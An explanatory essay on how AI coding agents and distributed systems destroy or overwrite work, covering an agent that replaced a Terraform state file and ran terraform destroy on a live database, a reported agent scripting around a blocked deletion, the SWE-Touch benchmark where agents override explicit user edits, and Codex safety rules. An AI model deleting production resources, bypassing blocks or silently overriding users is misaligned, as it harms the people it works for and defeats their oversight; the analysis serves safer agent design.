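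The fault was a race condition, a bug that appears only when events happen in a particular order. After the outage, engineers built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design did not have the bug, which later changes had introduced. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about software failures, points out that the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing batches and the rollback record were all meant to make the system more reliable. Each was reasonable on its own, but the way they interacted caused the failure.

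### How a state file made a live site look disposable

Alexey Grigorev describes the second incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS. He already used Terraform to manage the course platform for DataTalks.Club, a community he runs that offers free technical courses. Claude Code advised keeping the new site separate, but he added it to the existing setup so that the two could share a private network, to save $5 to $10 a month.

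Terraform records what it manages in a file called the state, which connects each item in the written description to a real object. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the description includes a server called `foo`, and the state records that `foo` is the AWS server `i-abcd1234`. That entry puts the real server under Terraform's management, so Terraform can change or delete it. If the entry were missing, Terraform would create a new server instead. Early prototypes identified objects by labels attached to them, but not every type of object could carry a label.

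HashiCorp's *State* explains that Terraform stores this file on the user's computer by default, and recommends shared storage instead. Grigorev thought his was in shared storage, but it was on his old computer. On the new one, Terraform found no state and started to create the whole platform again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

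Grigorev asked the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to work out which resources were new and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive of the Terraform folder from his old computer and told the agent about it, so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one.

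The agent then had trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time and said it would run `terraform destroy`. It explained that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them with Terraform "would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". According to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*, this command removes every object that the configuration manages. The state file in the folder determined which objects those were.

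| Moment | What the state file listed | What `terraform destroy` would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run on the new computer | Nothing | Nothing |
| After Grigorev stopped that run | Duplicates created that evening | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The live course platform | The live course platform |

The agent's reason applied to the live platform as well as the duplicates, because Terraform had created both. The older file was a record of the live platform, but the agent treated it as a list of that evening's duplicates.

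### What DataTalks.Club lost and how it recovered

According to *Incident 1424* in the AI Incident Database, the command removed the private network, the cluster that ran the application, the load balancers, the administrators' gateway machine, the database and its automated snapshots. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a snapshot every night at 2 AM. Then he found that the deletion had also removed the snapshots. Around midnight he paid for a higher AWS support tier, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. The support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account, and AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the recovered database had 1,943,200 rows. He believed that without that snapshot, the records of older courses would have been lost permanently.

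### The agent's part and the operator's part

Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he again says he doesn't blame Claude. He had rejected Claude's advice to keep the projects separate, and he was running it in a mode that skips requests for permission. He told Claude about the archive before checking that the deletions had finished. He also saw Claude run `terraform destroy` and let it continue, because he thought the command would delete only the duplicates.

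The agent's mistakes came later. In the interview, Grigorev says he had told it not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. It worked from such a list while deleting resources individually, but then switched to `terraform destroy`, which deleted whatever the state file contained. The agent had replaced that file itself, so it had better information than Grigorev about what the command would do. He had approved deleting the duplicates and didn't know that the target had changed.

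Fortune (2026) traced the incident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The mistake explains why the duplicates existed, but the missing state file could not have caused the deletion, since an empty state gives Terraform nothing to delete. Terraform could delete the live platform only after the agent unpacked the archive.

These details come almost entirely from Grigorev, and the database entry relies on his post and a news article. His two accounts differ slightly on how the agent proposed the command. In the first, it said it couldn't finish the job another way, while in the second it said that deleting things one by one was boring. In both, it unpacked the archive and he saw the command.

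His instruction to delete only the new resources was fairly precise. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents given vaguer clean-up requests, such as "cancel those old jobs", often act on things the user did not authorise.

### Checking and deleting in one step

Amazon's clean-up and Grigorev's agent both relied on assumptions that were no longer true, and neither rechecked them immediately before deleting. The clean-up treated an old plan as unused, and the agent treated everything in the state file as a duplicate.

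Checking would have been easy. B could have looked up which plan the main endpoint was using. The agent could have run `terraform plan -destroy`, which shows what would be deleted without deleting it. It could also have checked when the database was created, since anything created before that evening couldn't be one of the duplicates.

Checking just before deleting still leaves a gap, as it did for Kleppmann's paused client, because A might apply plan 110 right after B checks. The storage therefore has to check and delete in one atomic step, which Route 53's batches could have done. B could have put the deletion of plan 110 in a batch that also deleted and recreated the main endpoint's pointer to plan 145. If A had already changed the pointer, the whole batch would have failed and plan 110 would have survived.

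A similar check could have stopped A from applying plan 110. If a record had held the current plan's number and each batch had to match it, A's batch would have failed because the number was by then 145. The plan numbers would then have worked much like fencing tokens.

Terraform has a check of this kind for saved plans. *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a discussion on HashiCorp's forum, explains that every state has a lineage (an identifier that stays the same throughout its history) and a serial number that goes up with each version. A saved plan includes both, and Terraform will not apply it if either differs from the current state.

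If the agent had saved a plan to delete the duplicates before it unpacked the archive, Terraform would have rejected the plan afterwards because the older state file came from a separate history. A plan saved after unpacking would have matched the file's lineage and serial number, so somebody would have had to read it and notice that it included the live database. The agent would also have had to save a deletion plan and run it with `terraform apply`, because `terraform destroy` doesn't accept a saved plan.

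Terraform also has a command for replacing a state, which normally blocks the replacement if the lineages differ or the existing state has a higher serial number, according to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*. The agent bypassed these checks, apparently unintentionally, by unpacking an archive over the state file.

These checks also reject harmless actions. In *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another forum discussion, a user finds that Terraform won't apply a plan from a couple of days earlier and asks what has changed. Terraform had no direct way to show this, so the person replying suggests making a new plan and comparing the two as text. If several people or agents change the same infrastructure every hour, a plan may often go stale before anyone finishes reviewing it.

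Many services also offer no atomic check and delete whatever an authorised user names. Locks could instead cover more of the work, but this adds complexity. According to Kazuya's transcript, the DynamoDB team decided against locks that covered several endpoints for this reason.

### Quarantine before deletion

An agent can quarantine what it finds instead of deleting it immediately. It marks the item for deletion or takes it out of use, waits, and deletes it only if nobody has needed it in the meantime.

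Amazon's clean-up could have marked plan 110 and checked it again an hour later. The other Enactors would probably have replaced it with a newer plan by then, and deleting it would have been harmless. If plan 110 had still been in use, the clean-up could have left it alone.

The agent could have stopped the DataTalks.Club database instead of deleting it. The site would still have gone down, but Grigorev could have restarted the database without asking AWS for help. AWS had in effect kept a quarantined copy. According to its database manual, AWS support may be able to recover a deleted database for up to six days. Grigorev hadn't known about this, and recovery isn't guaranteed, so it would have been a poor safeguard to rely on.

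Quarantine uses storage, and Amazon had introduced its clean-up to avoid running out of records. The waiting period also has to be long enough for somebody to notice that the item is missing. A database that supports a monthly report can look unused for four weeks, so a one-week quarantine could easily end before anyone notices. Some data has to be deleted without a waiting period, for example if a customer has asked a company to erase it. Whoever finds a quarantined item next may also mistake it for abandoned work unless it is labelled with who put it there and when it can be deleted.

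### Deletion protection and separate backups

AWS lets customers protect a database so that any attempt to delete it fails until somebody switches the protection off (AWS, *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection*, 2018). Grigorev has since turned on this setting and a similar one in Terraform. Either would have stopped the agent's command from deleting the database, though the command could still have removed other parts of the platform.

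The extra step helps against accidents, but an agent with enough access can switch the protection off itself. Grigorev told Rootly about a social media post in which a user had blocked a deletion command and the coding agent wrote a Python script that did the same thing. He concluded that an agent shouldn't have access to the production database at all, which is sensible even though the story is second-hand. That would usually mean separate AWS accounts for testing and for live systems. Grigorev considered this too much work for one person and kept a single account, though he moved the new website to its own Terraform project. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, so he has to review every plan and run every deletion himself.

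Backups limit the damage when other safeguards fail, provided that the same command can't delete them too. According to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*, customers can keep a database's automated backups when they delete the database, but have to pay for the backups until they delete those too. Grigorev now exports a copy every night to storage that Terraform doesn't manage. A copy from 2 AM would still be missing anything students submitted between then and a deletion at 11 PM.

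He also tests the backups. Every night, a program creates a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to confirm that it works. It then stops the new database, so he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous night's copy. This deletion is also automated, so the program has to identify the right database every time.

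## Coding agents that find edits they did not make

AWS could recover Grigorev's database because it had kept a snapshot. But an edit that a programmer made ten minutes ago often exists in only one place, and an agent can erase it with a routine command.

### How a routine command erases uncommitted work

Git stores a version of a project each time somebody makes a commit. Between commits, people and agents edit files in a folder called the working tree, which is "dirty" if it contains uncommitted changes. Git can list those changes, but it records an author only when somebody commits, so an agent that finds a dirty tree can't learn from Git who made the changes.

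Suppose a user has spent the morning rewriting `prices.py` and hasn't committed it. An agent working on another file in the same folder runs the tests, and one fails because of the rewrite. The agent runs `git checkout -- prices.py` to restore a working version. Git overwrites the file with the version staged for the next commit or, if no changes to it are staged, the last committed version. `git reset --hard` would return every tracked file to the last commit. Neither command asks for confirmation, and Git has no copy of edits that were never staged, so the morning's work is lost unless the user's editor or a backup kept it.

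Programmers and agents use both commands to discard their own failed attempts. This is harmless as long as whoever runs the command made all the uncommitted changes.

bizurk's *Git worktrees for parallel agents* (2026) describes a programmer's first attempt to run two Claude Code agents in one repository. One agent switched to another branch, a separate line of commits, and wiped out the other's uncommitted edits. The other agent carried on and wrote code that referred to files that no longer existed. Git normally refuses to switch branches if that would overwrite uncommitted changes, so the first agent had probably forced the switch or discarded the edits beforehand.

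### Two writers sharing one index

Agents sharing a folder can also mix up their work without discarding anything. A working tree has only one index, and `git commit` by default saves everything in it, including files that somebody else staged.

In *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, Mikhalev (2026) measured how often one writer's file ends up in another writer's commit. The writers were two scripts, because this kind of problem shows up over thousands of tries and not in a dozen agent sessions. Each script created a new file in its own folder, staged it and committed it, 20 times per repeat. In one of the three set-ups, the scripts waited 200 milliseconds between staging and committing. The table gives the results when both scripts shared one working tree.

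| | No pause, 10 repeats | 200 ms pause, 10 repeats | No pause, 50 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to commit | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Commits made | 382 | 333 | 1,876 |
| Commits containing the other writer's file | 19 | 333 | 125 |
| Attempts where the other writer had already committed the file | 18 | 67 | 120 |
| Files that never reached any commit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When each script had its own working tree, all 2,800 attempts produced a commit, and none contained the other script's file.

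Git's `index.lock` stops two commands from changing the index at the same moment, but staging and committing are separate commands, so the other writer can stage a file between them. An AI agent that stages files in one tool call and commits in the next leaves a gap of seconds, much longer than Mikhalev's pause. However, the scripts did nothing but commit, while an agent may commit only a few times an hour, so agents would collide less often.

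Each script committed under its own name, so the mixed commits credit one script with the other's file. An agent that checks the project's history to see who owns a file could then contact the wrong party.

### What separate worktrees isolate

A Git repository can have several working trees, called worktrees, each in its own folder. Emacs Redux's *working with git worktrees in magit* (2026) explains that each worktree has its own index and its own HEAD, which marks the commit it is on. Git also doesn't allow the same branch to be open in two worktrees. One agent's `git reset --hard` therefore doesn't change the files in another agent's folder.

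The worktrees still share the rest of the repository, including the branches, settings, stash and hooks (Chaplinsky, 2026, *Git worktrees are not an isolation boundary for coding agents*). The stash holds uncommitted changes that a programmer has set aside with `git stash` to return to later. In Chaplinsky's demonstration, agent A stashes its work in one worktree, then agent B runs `git stash pop` in another and gets A's changes. A is left with the original version of its file and an empty stash. B may not have known that the stash held anyone else's work.

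Hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically, for example before each commit. An agent can install one from its own worktree, and Git will run it the next time the user commits in the main folder. Chaplinsky argues on a software company's blog for giving each agent a full copy of the repository instead of a worktree, but the post includes the commands, so anyone can repeat the demonstrations.

Some shared state is outside Git. *Why AI coding agents still overwrite each other's work* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that agents in separate worktrees may still connect to the same development database, where one can delete the other's test data.

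Worktrees also delay the discovery of some stale reads. Hall (2026) points out in *AI agent collisions* that if one developer changes a service while another writes a program for the old version, the conflict may not show up until somebody combines their work. By then both developers have normally committed their changes, so whoever combines them can compare the two versions without losing either.

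According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, a user can start each Claude Code session in a new worktree. When the user leaves the session, Claude Code checks for changed files, untracked files and new commits that would be deleted with the worktree. By default, it also blocks background sessions from editing the main folder until they move into a worktree. These checks are part of the software, so they don't depend on the model following an instruction.

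### OpenAI's rules for Codex

Many users still run agents in the same folder they work in, where the agent has only its instructions to guide it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes the instructions the company recommends giving its coding agent, Codex, for several situations.

| What the agent finds | What OpenAI tells it to do |
|---|---|
| Existing changes that it did not make | Never revert them unless the user explicitly asks |
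| Such changes in files it has recently touched | Read them carefully and work with them |
| Such changes in unrelated files | Ignore them |
| Unexpected changes that it notices while working | Stop immediately and ask the user how to proceed |

A separate rule bans destructive commands such as `git reset --hard` and `git checkout --` unless the user has requested or approved them.

The wording has changed little. A version that OpenAI (2025) used in October 2025 already contained all of these rules. In a version bundled with a 2026 release of Codex, OpenAI added that the agent should not amend a commit unless the user asks. Amending replaces the latest commit, which may be somebody else's if several agents share a branch.

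OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, doesn't include the rules about other people's changes. This doesn't show that OpenAI has dropped them, because the guide contains sample prompts for developers, not the full text that Codex runs with. Users can also replace the rules by supplying a different instruction file, which Codex reads instead of the instructions that OpenAI bundles with each model.

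The stated reason for the ban on reverting is that "these changes were made by the user". This is usually true when one person works with one agent, but it may be false when a second agent shares the folder, and then the rules work less well.

The ban still protects the second agent's work. But an agent that assumes the user made every foreign change may build on a half-finished experiment as if the user had approved it. Asking the user is also less useful, because the user may never have seen the change and may have to ask the other agent about it first. Foreign changes also become routine when three agents are editing instead of only the user, so an agent that stopped for each one would get little done.

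The rules also overlap. If an unrelated file changes while the agent is working, the agent should ignore the change under one rule and stop under another. It could reasonably ignore a change that can't affect its task and stop for one that might, but OpenAI leaves that to the agent's judgment.

Users have extracted Claude Code's instructions from the program and published them. Under versions from early 2026, the agent is supposed to investigate unfamiliar files, branches and locks before deleting or overwriting them, because they may be the user's work in progress. It is also supposed to investigate before interrupting anyone.

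### Rules written for several agents

In *Agent rules for git*, the developer Peter Steinberger (writing as steipete, 2025) assumes that other agents are editing nearby files. His agents may revert a file only if the change is their own or the user explicitly asks. An agent must ask the user before deleting a file that causes an error in an automatic check, since the file may be another agent's unfinished work. Destructive Git commands require a written instruction in the current conversation.

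He also has agents name the files they want to commit. When `git commit` is given a list of files, it saves only those and leaves out anything else in the index. Mikhalev's scripts ran the command without a list, and naming the files would probably have prevented most of the mixed commits. For new files, however, the command Steinberger recommends first clears the index, including anything another agent has staged. The other agent's files stay on disk, but that agent has to stage them again.

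Steinberger tells agents to coordinate before removing each other's edits. When a reader asked how agents should do that, he replied, "just pick different tasks". Another reader asked a Codex agent which other agents were running. The agent answered that it could see only its own session and offered to search the computer's list of processes. A third reader suggested running each agent in a named terminal window and telling every agent about the others.

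OpenAI's *Prompting* advises users against letting two Codex sessions modify the same files. Choosing separate tasks prevents many conflicts but doesn't help an agent that has already found one.

### Instructions to keep going

In its recommended Codex prompt, OpenAI also tells the agent to persist until the task is complete, to make reasonable assumptions, and not to end its turn with questions "unless truly blocked". In another version for the same model, OpenAI adds that the agent should try to resolve blockers itself.

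Suppose an agent has to add a discount to `prices.py` and finds that the file has changed since it last read it. It should stop under the rule on unexpected changes, but under the advice to persist it should read the new version, add the discount and mention the change in its final report. The specific rule should probably override the general one, though the prompt doesn't rank them. The agent could also decide that it isn't truly blocked, since it can continue.

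The conflict was sharper in OpenAI's October 2025 version, which included a mode where the agent may never ask for approval to run a command and must "always persist and work around constraints". The prompt still banned destructive commands, so an agent in this mode could neither discard somebody's changes nor ask permission to. It could only work around them or leave that part of the task undone.

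OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guide suggests telling the model to stop only if the task's scope changes significantly, it is blocked, the user has to make a decision, or the next step is irreversible or destructive. The choice then depends less on who made a change than on whether the agent can reverse its own next step. This works better in a folder with several agents, because an agent can often judge whether a step is reversible even if it doesn't know who owns the file. It can still misjudge a step that looks like ordinary editing, such as saving a new version of a file over somebody's uncommitted edit, which can destroy the only copy of that edit.

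The guide also describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the example, the agent could ask about `prices.py` and write tests for the discount while it waits.

### How SWE-Touch builds a conflicting edit

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*) built a test called SWE-Touch to find out what agents do when somebody changes the code during a task. In an existing collection of recorded coding sessions, they had found that 59% included changes attributed to the user.

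SWE-Touch starts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each report comes with tests that fail before the repair and should pass after it. The researchers first had three models attempt each task and noted which lines the attempts had in common, to find where an agent would probably work.

A separate agent, based on GPT 5.5, then wrote a small edit near those lines. The edit had to look like a confident programmer's honest mistake, without syntax errors or obvious sabotage. The researchers ran the tests in three situations:

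- With only the edit, the tests had to fail, so that accepting the edit couldn't solve the task.
- With only the known correct repair, they had to pass.
- With both, they had to fail, so that the agent couldn't succeed by adding the correct repair and leaving the edit alone.

Of 200 tasks, 150 had an edit that met all three conditions. For another 42, the edit didn't solve the task, but the correct repair no longer fitted the edited file, so the researchers couldn't test the two together. The remaining 8 had no usable edit and received only messages. The edits changed seven lines on average, about half as many as the correct repairs.

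SWE-Touch applies the edit when the agent reads or changes the relevant code, so what the agent has just read may be out of date by its next step. A simulated user sends a message with the edit, asking the agent to keep it. If the agent returns to that code, SWE-Touch tries to apply the same edit again, up to three times in total, and the messages become firmer.

One task concerns Django, which can use several databases at once. When a programmer renames a type of record, Django should update an entry in the database that the migration is changing, but a bug made it save the entry to the default database. The correct fix adds the database's name to the save command. The simulated user's edit instead makes Django skip the update for every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 corrected the save command but left the user's lines above it, so on any other database Django still skipped the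 update and never ran the corrected command. Without the edit, the same model had solved the task.

### How nine models did

Each model attempted the 200 tasks three times alone and three times with the conflicting edits.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with conflicting edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
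| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

Scores fell by 7.7 points on average. The two models that did best alone also lost the least, but the ranking below them changed considerably, with MiniMax M2.7 dropping from third alone to eighth with the edits. Companies have since released stronger models, so the average may not describe current ones.

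Of the 526 failed runs examined on tasks that the same model had solved alone, 63.3% ended with the conflicting code still active. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced that code with something else incorrect, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the affected code. Two runs of GPT 5.5 classified each failure and agreed on the main cause 93.9% of the time, and a third run settled disagreements. GPT 5.5 had also written the edits and was one of the models tested, so it may have been better at recognising the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

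Models that more often removed or revised the edit in these failed runs tended to lose less overall. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 79.3% of its failures, and MiniMax M2.5 in 15.4%. Claude typically removed the edit with `git checkout` or `git stash` and rewrote the code. To protect users' work, OpenAI forbids Codex to use `git checkout` this way without the user's approval. Claude, one of the most successful models on this test, often did what this rule forbids.

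Agents often failed even when they opposed the edit. In a separate sample of 90 runs, agents acted against the final edit in 64 and still failed in 18 of those. The agents that succeeded had not run more tests than those that failed, and the typical agent in both groups ran one test after the last edit.

### Controls and longer tasks

An interruption alone might make an agent do worse. To test this, the researchers gave seven of the models a helpful edit, a small correct step towards the repair. The models' average result changed by only 0.1 points, compared with a fall of 7.2 points when the same models received conflicting edits.

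They also separated the message from the code on four models.

| Change in points | GPT 5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Edit only | −1.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| Both | −2.0 | −1.5 | −12.0 | −3.0 |

Each figure comes from one run of 200 tasks, so a single task changes it by half a percentage point and small differences mean little. The edit caused most of the drop in MiniMax M2.7's score even when nobody asked the agent to keep it. Telling agents about the edit made no consistent difference, though it could have helped them find the conflict.

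Results on longer tasks were mixed. The researchers took 25 tasks each from two harder collections, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, where the correct repairs change hundreds of lines. They inserted three different edits, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the number of steps that the model had needed without the edits. Success rates fell by an average of 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. Several models solved almost no DeepSWE tasks even without the edits, so their scores could not fall much. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 68% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks both with and without the edits, but on DeepSWE it fell from 56% to 46%. That fall is five fewer successes out of 50 (two runs of 25 tasks), too few to measure the effect precisely. It does suggest that the strongest models, which lost little on short tasks, may lose more on long ones.

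### SyncMind and outdated knowledge

*SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project on a related problem, measures whether an agent can recover when other people have changed a repository since the agent last read it.

In that situation the agent should usually accept the current code and correct its own work. In SWE-Touch the current code contains a mistake, and an agent that accepts it fails the task. An agent that always adapted to the latest version could do well on the first kind of test and badly on SWE-Touch. In both cases the agent has to notice the change and then judge whether it fits what its principal wants.

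### Override, obey or ask

SWE-Touch scores an agent only on whether the tests pass, but its simulated user asks the agent to keep the edit. A typical request is "Please retain this implementation", and by the third message the user is supposed to insist that the agent stop rewriting the code. In the 150 fully validated tasks, an agent that keeps the edit and adds the standard repair still fails the tests.

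The user's request to keep the edit is explicit and more recent than the request for a working repair. An agent that silently removes the code puts its own reading of the bug report above what the user has just said. That reading could be wrong, since the agent doesn't have the tests that determine the score. Overriding the user can still be defended, because the edit prevents the repair the user also asked for.

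Obeying the user respects their authority over their own code but leaves the bug in place. If the agent explains why the bug remains, the user has the information to reconsider. SWE-Touch gives an agent that obeys and explains the same score as one that never noticed the conflict.

In ordinary use, asking the user is usually the best choice. The user has given two instructions that can't both be followed, and only they can say which matters more. They have just sent a message, so they can probably answer. The agent in the Django example could show them a short test in which a second database doesn't get the update, and ask whether it may remove the lines that cause this. If the user refused, it could leave the edit in place and offer the repair on a separate branch.

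The test leaves little room for agents to ask for clarification. The simulated user sends messages when the agent touches certain code, not when it asks a question. The model that plays the user is instructed to be confident and never express uncertainty, so an agent that asked would most likely be told again that the edit was correct. Tan and colleagues call the conflict a controlled extreme and suggest that future training should also reward agents for seeking clarification.

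It is also unclear whether the agents always recognised the messages as the user's. In one failed run, Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed all three as a prompt injection, meaning text that somebody has planted to make an agent follow their instructions. It wrote the correct repair but left three copies of the user's code in the final file. The agent didn't believe the messages came from the user, so it wasn't weighing the user's wishes against the task.

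### What the scores show about other agents' edits

The runs with an edit but no message are the most like finding another agent's work, because nobody announces the change and nobody with authority asks the agent to keep it. All four models did worse in these runs, by 1 to 9.5 points. This is evidence that some agents miss or mishandle a conflicting change even when they haven't been told to defer to it.

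SWE-Touch doesn't show that coding agents should remove edits they did not make. In SWE-Touch, nobody needs the edit, so deleting it does no harm. Another agent's edit normally belongs to another task. If one agent changes a function to return prices in cents, and a second finds this inconvenient and changes it back, the first agent's program may start charging a hundredth of the right amount. SWE-Touch would still count the second agent's work as a success if its own tests passed.

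The helpful edits don't test for this either, because an agent that deleted one and wrote the whole repair itself would still pass. An agent that distrusts every edit it didn't make could therefore score well in both conditions, although it would be destructive in a folder that several agents share.

A test of how agents treat each other's work would need a second task that depends on the edit and a score that counts both tasks. It would also need an owner of the edit who can answer questions and is sometimes right.

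## Teams of coding agents that claim tasks and leave them unfinished

An agent that finds an unfamiliar edit in a shared folder often can't tell who made it or why. When one company runs every agent on a project, it can have each agent claim a task before starting, so that the others know what to leave alone. But agents crash or stop halfway through tasks they have claimed, and their claims then keep other agents from taking over the work.

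### Cursor's shared file

Cursor, a company that makes coding agents, has run hundreds of them at once on a single project. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 that Cursor first gave all the agents equal status and let them coordinate through one shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

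Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take it when they already had it, and others changed the file without taking it. Even when locking worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

Lin doesn't break down the delay, but much of it could come from agents taking the lock in one tool call and releasing it in a later one, because they hold it while they reason in between. If each agent holds the lock for a minute per update, 20 agents can make at most 60 updates an hour in total, or an average of three each.

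Cursor then replaced the lock with a version check, a method known as optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. An agent that crashes no longer blocks access to the file, but its claim on a task may remain, and the version check can't detect that the claim is stale.

The check was simpler and more robust, but the project still made little progress. With nobody in charge, agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Such agents would probably also avoid a hard task that another agent had abandoned halfway.

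Cursor's next design gave agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and workers each completed one task and pushed their changes without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh. In one test, agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Hundreds of workers could push to the same branch with few conflicts. Cursor also tried adding an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but it became a bottleneck, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

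Lin's account is a company's description of its own product development, and it includes no controlled comparisons. Cursor introduced the roles, the judge and the fresh starts together, so it is hard to tell which helped most.

### Claims that Git settles

Anthropic tried a team with no planner or judge. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. They produced 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler can compile the Linux kernel.

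Each agent worked on its own copy of the project in a separate container. To claim a task, it wrote a text file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` in a folder called `current_tasks` and pushed the file to a central repository. By default, Git rejects a push if the central repository has commits that the sender's copy lacks. If two agents claimed the same task, the first push succeeded and Git rejected the second. The second agent then had to pull the latest version, found the other claim, and picked another task.

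In a simplified version of these commands, from course slides at UT Austin, the claim file contains the agent's name. The name shows readers who claimed the task and lets Git detect competing claims. If two agents created claim files with the same filename and identical contents, Git would merge them without reporting a conflict, and both agents could start the task.

An agent that finished its task merged the others' changes, pushed its own and removed its claim. Carlini's description mentions no expiry time for claims. One agent accidentally ran a command that killed its own process and ended the loop that kept it running. If this happened mid-task, the agent's claim would stay in the central repository and its unpushed work would stay in its container, so another agent would find the claim but none of the work.

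Claims also failed to separate the agents when they all had to work on one large job. While the compiler was failing hundreds of independent tests, each agent could take a different one. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini divided the job with a test script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new one. If the kernel failed, the new compiler had made a mistake in the files it compiled. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files.

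Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive progress files and update them frequently. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches and remaining tasks. Carlini thought these files were helpful but didn't test the team without them.

### A thousand agents and a shared database

In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that software can check automatically. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its agents wrote the proof in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

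In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) explains that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. Moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which links each statement to the smaller statements agents have split it into, solved this. An agent can ask the platform which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Each statement has its own file, so agents can work in parallel without editing the same one.

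In a new experiment, which Martin reported in November, Anthropic replaced Prove2Me with general-purpose tools. This time 1,000 agents, using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with some help from 47 lemmas proved in the first project. A lead agent split up the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers. Each agent had its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and Git branch. The agents used a shared Postgres database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. The database's transactions let many agents write at once, which Cursor's locked file did not allow. If a task was unclear, a helper was supposed to ask the lead.

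Agents on a shared machine can get in each other's way even if they never touch the same file. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Separate sandboxes also solved this problem, which claiming tasks would not have prevented.

Lean made unfinished work unusually easy to assess. If a helper logs a statement as proved, another agent can run the checker to find out whether it is. Most software has only tests, which can pass on code that is wrong or incomplete. The database may therefore work less well for ordinary projects, where agents have to rely more on each other's notes.

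### Pull requests that nobody merged

Anthropic tested teams on an ordinary software project in August 2026. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried five models and three prompts. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and the third put one agent in charge as CEO. The prompt made little difference.

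Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposals to merge commits into the project's main version. A pull request stays open until somebody merges or closes it. In the groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed only a few. The requests often conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them.

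| Models | What happened to the pull requests | How far agents shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Agents merged a very low fraction | They worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Agents merged most of them | The typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Agents merged most of them | They shared files much more |

Anthropic measured sharing with a score between 0 and 1. For one agent and one file, the score is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is the average across files, weighted by the proportion of each file that the agent wrote. For example, an agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another has file scores of 0 and 0.8, with weights of 1 and 0.2, so its overall score is 0.16 divided by 1.2, or about 0.13. An agent that wrote only the 20% would score 0.8. Anthropic reports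 the median agent's score in each group.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. This makes merging easy, but Git detects only overlapping changes to the text. For example, one agent might write combat code for the game that needs a weapon's strength as a number, while another writes inventory code that stores it as a word. Git would merge their files without reporting a conflict. Two agents may also each write a system for saving the game. Carlini saw a lot of this kind of duplication and assigned one agent to combine duplicated code.

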